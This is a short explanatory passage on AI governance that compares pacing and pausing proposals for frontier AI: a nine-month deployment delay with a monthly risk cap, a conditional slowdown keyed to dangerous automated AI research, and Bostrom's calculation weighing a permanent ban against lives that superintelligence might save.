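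Pacing largely avoids the problems of overhang and permanence, but its value depends on how strict the limit is. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making companies wait about nine months after training a model before they use it for AI research. The group would ideally cap the risk each company may take, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. Under that cap, three companies that each used their full allowance for a year would together create about a 30% risk.

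IFP, an American think tank, proposes slowing AI development only under certain conditions. Regulators would first identify the kinds of automated AI research that could pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move resources towards safer research or wider use of existing AI. This policy would do little harm if the danger never appeared, but it relies on regulators recognising the danger in time.

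A permanent ban is the hardest kind of pause to justify, because people would keep dying from causes that superintelligence might have prevented. Bostrom calculates that launching superintelligence immediately gives people longer lives on average than never launching it, unless the risk of extinction is above 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the average life, that threshold falls to 33%. Counting future generations justifies a permanent ban only if superintelligence can't be made safe or people can have a very good future without it. Even Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban with no fixed end, appear to favour building superintelligence eventually.
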